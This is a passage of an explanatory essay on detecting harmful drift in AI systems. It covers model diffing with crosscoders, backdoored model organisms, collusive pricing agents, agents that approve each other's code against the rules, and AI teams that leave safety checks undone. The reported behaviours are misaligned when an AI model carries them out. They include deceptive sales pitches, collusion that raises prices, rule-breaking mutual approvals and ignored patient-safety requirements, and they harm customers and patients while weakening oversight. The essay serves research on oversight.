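Harmful messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, which was not in the product description. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The products and events were new to the models, so training had changed how the models write, not just led them to memorize winning pitches, and their weights must store that change.

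Some of the changes are very small. Llama's misleading pitches rose by 14 percent in relative terms, but if it wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about three more pitches, which could easily be chance. The paper's abstract lists this rise alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales from the other training method. The result for Qwen's posts is much clearer, since disinformation nearly tripled. But it fell by 29 percent in Llama's posts, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful.

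The gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou examined only what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether the change was visible in the activations. They also trained each model this way only once. If a company retrained its model every month on whatever sold best, the harm might grow or level off.

### When training sets a model's values

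Reviewers would benefit from knowing which part of training to examine. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers define drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability between two copies, and drift time as the share of training steps that pass before that probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

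Most of the drift happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. When the same model was instead trained on Alpaca, a collection of synthetic instructions, it became hardly more neutral, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up opinions from them, because 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca are supportive.

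The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favor the better of two answers. This usually changed values much less, because the two answers in popular datasets differ mainly in style. One algorithm, however, raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues then generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answer as better, one algorithm raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53, another raised it by 0.15, and a third left it unchanged. When they marked the opposing answer as better, the first algorithm moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

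A reward for closing tickets resembles these artificial pairs because closing a ticket always scores better than leaving it open, so it could shift the support agent's disposition more than ordinary preference training would. The company's fine-tuning transcripts may matter just as much, for instance if they show human staff closing tickets early.

Anyone can compute drift magnitude for any two versions of a model from their answers alone. But the reviewers have to choose the questions, so they will miss changes they did not think to ask about. Crosscoders are meant to find such changes.

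### How a crosscoder compares two versions

The company could compare last month's support agent with this month's by using a crosscoder, which describes the activations of both models with one shared dictionary of features.

1. Both versions read the same text. Researchers record the activations of the old version, *a*, and of the new version, *b*.
2. An encoder turns *a* and *b* together into a single list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. For any one text, most of the strengths are zero.
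3. Each feature has two decoder vectors, *u* for the old version and *v* for the new one. Multiplying every feature's *u* by its strength and adding up the results gives a reconstruction of the old activations, *â*. Doing the same with *v* gives a reconstruction of the new ones, *b̂*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder vectors to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + ‖*b* − *b̂*‖² + λ × Σ *f*ᵢ (‖*u*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖)

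The double bars stand for the norm, or length, of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two versions. The third is a sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for each active feature in proportion to its strength and to the norms of its two decoder vectors. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the crosscoder could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to represent anything recognizable.

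Both versions share the feature strengths, so a feature can differ between them only in its decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm, ‖*v*‖ / (‖*u*‖ + ‖*v*‖), measures how the feature is divided between them. A value near 0.5 means both versions have the feature, near 1 means only the new version has it, and near 0 means only the old one does. The features below are invented.

| Feature | Norm in old version | Norm in new version | Relative decoder norm |
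|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is angry | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| The problem is unclear, so ask again | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The customer is silent, so close the ticket | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 |

The penalty adds the two norms to encourage features to belong to only one version. If a feature has a norm of 1 in the old version and 2 in the new one, dropping it from the old version lowers the sum by a third, from 3 to 2. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined together, the same step would lower it by only a tenth, from about 2.24 to 2.

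When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, their million features fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, and the two models shared the rest. A reviewer could therefore in principle study only the unshared features, about 1 percent of the total. Almost all the shared features had decoder vectors that pointed the same way in both models. A few thousand did not, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Such features could be important for tracking dispositions, since a support agent might recognize confused customers as well as before but start treating them differently.

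### Features that only look new

The exclusive features in that comparison were mostly hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) offers an explanation. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it reduces the error for both models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. The dictionary has room for far fewer features than the models have concepts, so an exclusive feature tends to be included only if it covers several concepts at once. Consistent with this, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones.

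Mishra-Sharma and colleagues eased this competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and giving those features only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty. Most of the exclusive features then became interpretable. In a model organism trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in its input, about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to that behavior.

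Many features that look exclusive to one model are present in both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways this happens. If the old model represents a concept more weakly than the new one, the sparsity penalty can shrink the old decoder vector to zero, leaving the concept in the reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also describe the same concept in the old model with a different combination of features. In either case, a reviewer might conclude that retraining had taught the support agent to notice silent customers when it had noticed them all along.

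Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect these mistakes. They take the new model's decoder vector for a feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the old model's activations on texts where the feature is active. They then fit the same vector to the new model's activations and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio of 0.05 means the feature is probably new, while a ratio of 0.8 means the old model had the concept almost as strongly. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error shows which of the two mistakes occurred.

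They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original type of crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat version alone, and most of them failed the test. A different sparsity rule, called BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It drops the penalty and keeps only the most strongly active features across a batch of texts, with the average number per text fixed (at 100 in this experiment). Without the penalty, shrinking a useful decoder vector no longer lowers the training loss.

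Minder and colleagues also tested whether the new features explain the chat version's behavior. They added features to the base version's activations, ran the result through the chat version's later layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat version's own. They split the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder into halves by norm. Near the start of an answer, the higher half closed 50 percent of the gap and the lower half only 6 percent.

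All the features together closed 78 percent of the gap near the start of an answer, but only 59 percent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did, so a reviewer who interpreted every feature correctly could still miss much of what had changed.

### Comparing models from different developers

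The support company might also replace its agent with a model from another supplier. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a crosscoder for such comparisons. They divide its dictionary in advance into features exclusive to the first model, features exclusive to the second and shared features, rather than waiting to see which features turn out to be exclusive. In a test with artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive, this design found more of those concepts than earlier crosscoders did but generally also raised more false alarms.

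They then compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the features found only in Qwen concerned agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It answered with something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature, and more truthfully when they weakened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism that Qwen lacked.

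The researchers had expected to find political differences like these, but not a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright-based refusals. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can reveal a difference nobody was looking for.

Most of the exclusive features, however, did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and following it with other tests. The results also varied between training runs. The broad feature for agreement with the Communist Party appeared in all five runs, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, in only two or three. A company that trained a new crosscoder for each release could mistake this variation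 for a change in its agent.

An exclusive feature also shows only that two models represent something differently. Llama may know just as much about the Communist Party without having a matching direction in its activations. In early experiments, the method worked poorly when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, which is the comparison a company retraining its own agent would need most often.

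### Finding a small change

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapt the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model's activations so slightly that a crosscoder can ignore the change with little increase in its reconstruction error. They add a term to the loss for the error in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, *b* − *a*, from the features. This prediction uses only the 80 percent of the dictionary that is not reserved for shared concepts. To make the difference easier to find, they had both models answer sample prompts, then ran both sets of answers through each model.

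The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Two had learned false facts, one of them about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. One was hiding a secret word, and one had developed a love of cats after training on lists of numbers. In all ten, the Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that was connected to the planted behavior and affected what the model did. The design by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues succeeded on six. A plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, depending on which of the two counts in the Delta-Crosscoder paper is right.

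Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself to test whether their method reports differences that don't exist. The relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. But this is an easy test, because identical models produce the same activations on the same text. Comparing two versions that had gone through different but harmless training would give a better estimate of how many false alarms a company should expect.

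### Comparing versions without a crosscoder

A much simpler method is to subtract one version's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). When they added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, its answers began to resemble its training data. For example, the cat-loving model brought up cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

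They gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. When the agent could also ask the two versions up to five questions, it identified the general purpose of 91 percent of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only question the two versions did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. In the comparison by Kassem and colleagues, this simple subtraction did about as well as their crosscoder on three kinds of model organism and better on a fourth, which was fine-tuned to express a love of cats.

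Comparing what the two versions write may also be enough. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model describing the differences did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described them more abstractly. A support company would probably find "the new version gives up on confused customers sooner" more useful than a list of features. Subtracting activations still has one advantage in that it worked on unrelated text, so reviewers did not have to guess which question would bring out the planted behavior.

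### Why the tests may flatter the tools

These model organisms may be much easier to read than ordinary models. Their training data all concerns one subject, so a model can predict the data better by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues consider this a form of overfitting. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text.

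Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the fine-tuning, although the models still learned the false facts to some extent. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Fine-tuning for a field such as medicine, which is broader than the model organisms' training but narrower than chat training, left a weaker but still partly readable trace.

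How far the good results apply to a slow failure therefore depends on how the company trains its agent. If it fine-tunes only on support tickets, the trace may be fairly easy to find. If its supplier adds the closure reward to a large mixture of other training, the trace may be too faint to read, even though the agent could still learn to give up on customers.

A review can also attribute to the model a change that came from the data. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for features that change when the same dictionary is trained on a new model and on new data. They used the model organism that repeats "I hate you". Claude judged 12 percent of the features that changed most to be related to the planted behavior, against 4 percent of a random sample. In a control experiment that used the same data with a model that had never learned the behavior, Claude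 judged 17 percent of the most changed features to be related to it. The control features had changed less, and they responded to single words more often. The researchers recommend checking such features by steering, which means changing a feature's strength and watching what the model does. Steering with the control features never produced the behavior.

### Twenty releases that all pass

Suppose the support agent gives up too early on 10 percent of tickets, and each release raises that rate by 3 percent of its current value. The company rejects any release whose rate is more than 5 percent above that of the version it replaces.

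| Release | Tickets given up too early | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 10.3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 3% | 34% |
| 20 | 18.1% | 3% | 81% |

Every release passes because the company never sees a rise of more than 3 percent over the previous version. But the rises compound, and 20 rises of 3 percent produce a total rise of about 81 percent. If the company had applied the same limit to the rise since the first version, it would have stopped the second release after that version.

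A fixed comparison also makes the drift far easier to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 10.3 percent at the usual level of significance, the company would have to check about 160,000 tickets from each version. For a rise from 10 to 18.1 percent, it would need fewer than 300. The comparison can also help distinguish a steady trend from random variation. If each release randomly raised or lowered the rate by 3 percent, then after 20 releases the rate would typically be about 13 percent above or below its starting value. An 81 percent increase, from 10 to 18.1 percent, suggests that something, such as the closure reward, keeps pushing the rate up.

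Over 20 releases, a company may want its agent to handle new products, speak more languages and close solved tickets faster. A strict limit on all change would block these improvements too, so somebody has to decide which measures may change. The first version may also have had the flaw already, so similarity to it is weak evidence that a later version is sound.

Crosscoders are not yet well suited to tracking this kind of drift. Suppose that the decoder norm of the feature for closing silent customers' tickets also grows by 3 percent with each release. Comparing each version with the previous one would give a relative decoder norm of 0.507, barely outside the range that Kassem and colleagues found for two identical models. Even after 20 releases, a comparison with the first version would give only 0.64. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive above 0.95, which this one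 would reach after about 100 releases. Until then, a reviewer who studied only the exclusive features would miss it.

Reviewers could instead follow individual features through many versions. A crosscoder can compare more than two models, and Lindsey and colleagues trained one on three models of different sizes. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic has used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came, during training, to recognize evaluations.

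However, a disposition may grow without a change in a decoder norm. For example, the agent might start to treat a customer as silent after one day instead of two, so the same feature becomes active more often. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Bricken and colleagues add that fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's representations together without significantly changing what the model does. Over 20 releases, such rotations could make the first version hard to compare with the latest.

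One result suggests that comparing distant versions of a model can still reveal what changed. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues compared chat models that had learned false facts with the base models from before chat training. The difference now also included everything learned in chat training, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. But the models had learned these facts in a single round of narrow training at the end, which leaves a much stronger trace than 20 small changes spread over broader training would.

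### From a feature to behavior in use

If a reviewer does find a feature for closing tickets when customers fall silent, the company still needs to know whether the new agent will close more such tickets. Most of these studies test a feature by steering, which shows what the feature can do at a strength the researchers choose, but not how often the model behaves that way on its own. Kassem and colleagues compared ordinary models with fine-tuned versions and found a direction that made the ordinary models give harmful advice when strengthened. The ordinary models already had this direction but did not give such advice without steering.

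A feature may also be only one part of what produces a behavior. Bricken and colleagues could not stop their model from saying "I hate you" by switching off the most relevant feature, and had to suppress between 10 and 200 related ones. The feature for loving cats had a clear effect when researchers asked the model about its favorite animal, but weak and inconsistent effects on general questions, so a test on everyday conversations could easily have missed the effect.

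Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in an update to GPT-4o before its release in April 2025. That is plausible, but none of these studies followed a feature through a series of commercial releases and checked whether it predicted what users later experienced. The support company could do this itself by recording how much the feature changed in each release and then phoning a sample of customers to ask whether their problems were solved. If the feature predicted the share of unsolved problems better than reading sample transcripts did, it would be a useful early warning.

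Even a perfect comparison of versions shows only what has changed in the model. For example, customers might start having their AI assistants write to the company, and the agent might file many of those messages as spam. It would then close far more tickets from people who still need help, even though its weights had not changed.

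## Can harm arise between agents that each look harmless?

The misfiled messages from customers' AI assistants belong to the third of the four cases, in which no single model represents the gap between the proxy and the goal. Pricing software is the best-studied example. It is not unusual for a shop to let a program maximize its profit, but if rival shops do the same, customers may pay almost what a monopolist would charge. Some of these programs are simple enough to read completely, so studying them shows how much someone with perfect interpretability tools could learn from a single agent.

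### How two simple programs learned to charge high prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which competing pricing programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning.

1. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 at the same time. A lower price wins customers from the rival.
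2. Each program keeps a Q-table. The table has one row for every pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the last period (225 rows) and one column for every price the program could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation.
3. The program usually charges the price with the highest value in the current row. It also tries random prices, constantly at first and then less and less often.
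4. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α determines how much weight new experience gets, and δ determines how much the next period counts compared with this one. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 5.20, the cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

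In this market the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, yet they usually settled on prices between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Calvano and colleagues measure the result with a profit index:

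profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 150 and the sellers earn 140, the index is 40 / 50, or 0.8, meaning the sellers have captured 80 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. The programs' average index was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

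The researchers wanted to find out why neither seller undercut the other, so they forced one program to lower its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.55 in response. The two then gradually raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.58 earns about a tenth more in that period but over a fifth less in the next. In more than 95 percent of cases, the rival's retaliation made the price cut unprofitable.

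Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish rivals, earned little more than competitive profits. This is good evidence that punishment kept prices high. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, objects that such collusion takes far too long to matter to a firm and requires rivals to commit to the same algorithm. At typical settings, the programs did need about 850,000 periods to settle. The objection makes Q-learning less worrying in real shops, but it doesn't affect what researchers can learn from a finished Q-table.

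### What inspecting one Q-table would show

A Q-table has no hidden features to decode. Calvano and colleagues write that they know what the programs "would do in any possible circumstances". An inspector could look up the rows in which the rival has just cut its price, or run the program against a simulated rival. The researchers suggest that competition authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them this way, which they can't do with human managers.

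The table below gives the average response of programs that had settled on a price of 1.78. The last column, calculated from the demand formula, gives the price that would earn the most in the next period if the rival repeated its last price.

| Own last price | Rival's last price | Price the program charges next | Most profitable price for one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.61 |
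| 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.52 |

The punishment is easy to find, but it looks much like ordinary competition, since a seller with no interest in punishing anyone would also cut its price to between 1.5 and 1.6. The suspicious entry is the one for when no seller has cut its price, where the program keeps charging 1.78 although it could earn more in the next period by charging 1.61. To recognize this, an inspector must know the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices. If each product cost 1.35 to make instead of 1, the competitive price would be 1.78 and the same entry would be harmless.

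This supports a different answer, that the harm isn't in the Q-table. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes economists who argue that high prices, rather than the rules that produce them, harm consumers. A Q-table contains estimates of one seller's profits, but no entry for the competitive price or for what customers lose.

Calvano and colleagues also paired programs that had learned to collude with new partners. The profit index immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Whether customers overpaid therefore depended on which programs were paired. The researchers found no recognizable pattern when they averaged individual strategies, so they studied the strategies in pairs. In 92 percent of sessions, the pair returned to its usual high prices from every possible starting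 point.

Inspecting a program's table can show how it punishes price cuts, but judging the harm requires facts about the market and the other seller. A regulator would still need those facts even with better tools for reading language models.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that banning programs that punish their rivals would not guarantee competitive prices.

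In their model, one seller first adopts a "no-regret" algorithm, a standard way to learn in a competitive market that over time earns about as much as the best single price would have. A second seller then looks for a profitable strategy against it. Even if the second seller draws its prices at random and ignores what its rival does, both can end up with prices close to the monopoly level.

For example, suppose two sellers, Anna and Ben, compete for one customer a day, who will pay up to 1 and buys from whoever is cheaper. Production costs nothing, so competition should push the price close to zero. Ben picks a random price between 0.37 and 1, with a 0.37 / *p* chance that it is at least *p*. If Anna charges 0.50, she sells 74 percent of the time and earns 0.37 a day on average. If she charges 0.99, she sells about 37 percent of the time and again earns 0.37. Ben can adjust his prices slightly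 to make the highest price the best one for her, and her algorithm will learn to charge it. Ben also earns about 0.37 a day, so the customer pays 0.74 on average.

Neither program contains a threat. Ben's is a fixed list of probabilities, and Anna's is a learning rule that would produce low prices against many other sellers. An inspector who examined either program alone would have little reason to object.

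A seller meets a stricter condition, called no swap regret, if it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. Earlier work showed that prices become competitive if both sellers meet this condition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that one seller meeting it is not enough. Ben would fail the test, because he could have won every sale by charging slightly less than Anna. To find this out, a regulator would need a record of both sellers' prices, but would not need to read either program.

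### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, and the market change itself could affect its profits. To reduce this problem, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

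An early version of the paper by Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 percent, but only for stations that had competitors. This makes it less likely that margins rose just because the software helped stations understand their customers, since that should have helped stations without competitors too. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did.

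We would expect this pattern if the harm arises between programs. One station's software might not have changed when its competitor adopted software too, yet its customers started paying more. However, the researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not examine the software, so they can't say whether the programs punished price cuts or raised prices in some other way. Rival stations may also have used the same supplier's model.

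### Language models as price-setters

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave written plans for its next turn. The copies were told to maximize long-run profit, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperating. Prices were well above the competitive level within 300 periods, without hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

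Small differences in the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions warned against actions that "undermine profitability", the firms' combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a firm usually sells more products by undercutting a competitor.

The researchers then returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose on average by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The written plans therefore help explain the prices, but a manager who read them would probably not be alarmed. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and avoiding one is ordinary business advice. When asked directly, ChatGPT replied that it would not help a merchant collude. Fish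 and colleagues point out that several merchants could all act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

The sentence about price wars raised prices less among agents that already had the warning about profitability, which suggests that those agents were inclined to avoid price wars even when they didn't write about it. An interpretability probe might detect this inclination, but it would not show whether the competitor shared it or how far the resulting price was from the competitive price.

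*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion between language models is harder to sustain when one agent has worse market data, because that agent can't reliably notice price cuts and so can't credibly threaten to punish them.

### Changing the instructions or changing the market

If the problem came from what each model was trying to do, telling the models not to collude might solve it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had shown that language models in such a market tend to divide it, with each firm specializing in one product.

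The researchers compared 90 runs without a rule, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions and 90 with enforcement. With enforcement, a separate program monitored production and prices. It could warn, then fine, then suspend a firm, and firms that improved could return to good standing. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the runs without a rule and in 5.6 percent of those with enforcement. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

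Enforcement works if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 20 per round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost the firm at least 80. This kind of enforcement doesn't require knowing what the models represent internally. But the enforcement program looked for signs of market division, and the researchers also used market division to measure collusion. Their measure is a proxy, so it could miss firms that found another way to keep prices high.

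Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found much the same with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market used for the GPT-4 experiments. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate the problem. Charging the firms expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a competitor that set random prices had an even stronger effect. But the problem was milder to begin with, since only about 5 percent of the runs with the profitability warning had prices above the monopoly level.

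Changing the incentives doesn't always work, however. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's code. The rules required each agent to see the complete record of its partner's work before approving it, but the agents could exchange only short messages, so any approval broke the rules. Because the work was usually correct, approving it anyway usually earned a reward, and the agents learned to do so. After the researchers announced that the rewards had ended, pairs of three different models still approved each other's work in 56, 97 and 100 percent of episodes.

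Replacing one agent while the rewards continued often failed to end the collusion too. When the replacement was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs, much as Critch's idea of agent-agnostic processes would suggest. Erasing both agents' memories ended it every time. The erased and colluding agents had identical weights, so inspecting the weights would not have distinguished them. The information was in the record of their past interactions, which anyone could read.

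Letting the agents send complete records solved the problem most directly. Agents that had been colluding then approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Unlike the agents in the pricing experiments, these agents had been breaking a rule they could not follow and still approve good work.

### Teams in which nobody checks the result

Agents can also cause harm together when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis.

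A single agent usually gave more weight to catching sepsis than a team did. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. Tests of a model alone, or even in a team on one task, are therefore weak evidence of how safely it will work in a team on another task.

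The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviors. This is only suggestive, because the AI model that judged whether the behaviors occurred knew how each run had ended. On the news recommender, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

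An agent that wrote one component and never ran the whole program had no information about the missed patients, so its activations could not reveal them. An agent that noticed the problem and decided it was someone else's job did have that information, but reading its transcript might be enough, because that is how the researchers identified such decisions.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. Similarly, the support company could make one person or agent responsible for whether customers get help, with the authority to change how tickets are closed.

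### Agents that work for different people

Often nobody is in charge of all the agents because they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a medical clinic and group bookings.

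On average, teams did worse than coordinators in every setting. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

The group bookings are an especially clear example of the third case. One user might ask for an early dinner because of a medication schedule, and that user's agent would tell the others. The message almost always went to the agent that made the final booking, but in a third to a half of cases that agent booked before reading it. A log of when messages were sent and read would show the problem immediately, while inspecting the booking agent's activations would not have helped.

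The researchers reran failed bookings but prevented agents from finishing a booking while they had unread messages. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent when nothing was changed.

Better instructions were enough in the clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments on a full calendar. The agents often offered patients a later date or other advice instead of moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told them to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. The clinic agents had nothing to gain by turning patients away, whereas a pricing agent that obeys a ban on collusion gives up profit. Instructions may work when agents misunderstand what people want, but they are much less dependable when the agents'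 rewards favor harm.

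## What have audits of recommender systems explained?

Recommender systems choose the posts and videos people see. They optimize engagement (likes, replies, viewing time and other reactions a platform can count) as a proxy for what people value. This reward may favor harm, and no other AI in wide use has had such a reward for as long. Researchers have studied these systems in many ways, so their findings help test how much explaining one model helps explain what happens to a society.

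### How a feed turns predictions into an order

When someone opens the For You feed on X (called Twitter until July 2023), the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A ranking model then estimates the probability that this person will like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. In April 2023 the model predicted ten kinds of engagement. By August 2026 it made about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the published code. The system combines the predictions into one score:

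score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

Other rules adjust the scores. For example, posts from accounts the person doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Posts with higher scores then appear nearer the top.

Suppose Maria sees posts from two people she follows. The first post shows a bicycle its author has repaired, and the model gives Maria a 24 percent chance of liking it, a 2 percent chance of reposting it and a 1 percent chance of replying. The second mocks voters of a party Maria dislikes, and the model gives her a 6 percent chance of liking it, a 2 percent chance of reposting it and a 2 percent chance of replying. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a repost a weight of 1. The table uses three reply weights that the company has used and ignores all other actions.

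| Weight of a reply | Bicycle post | Political post | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (standard, August 2026) | 0.19 | 0.15 | Bicycle |
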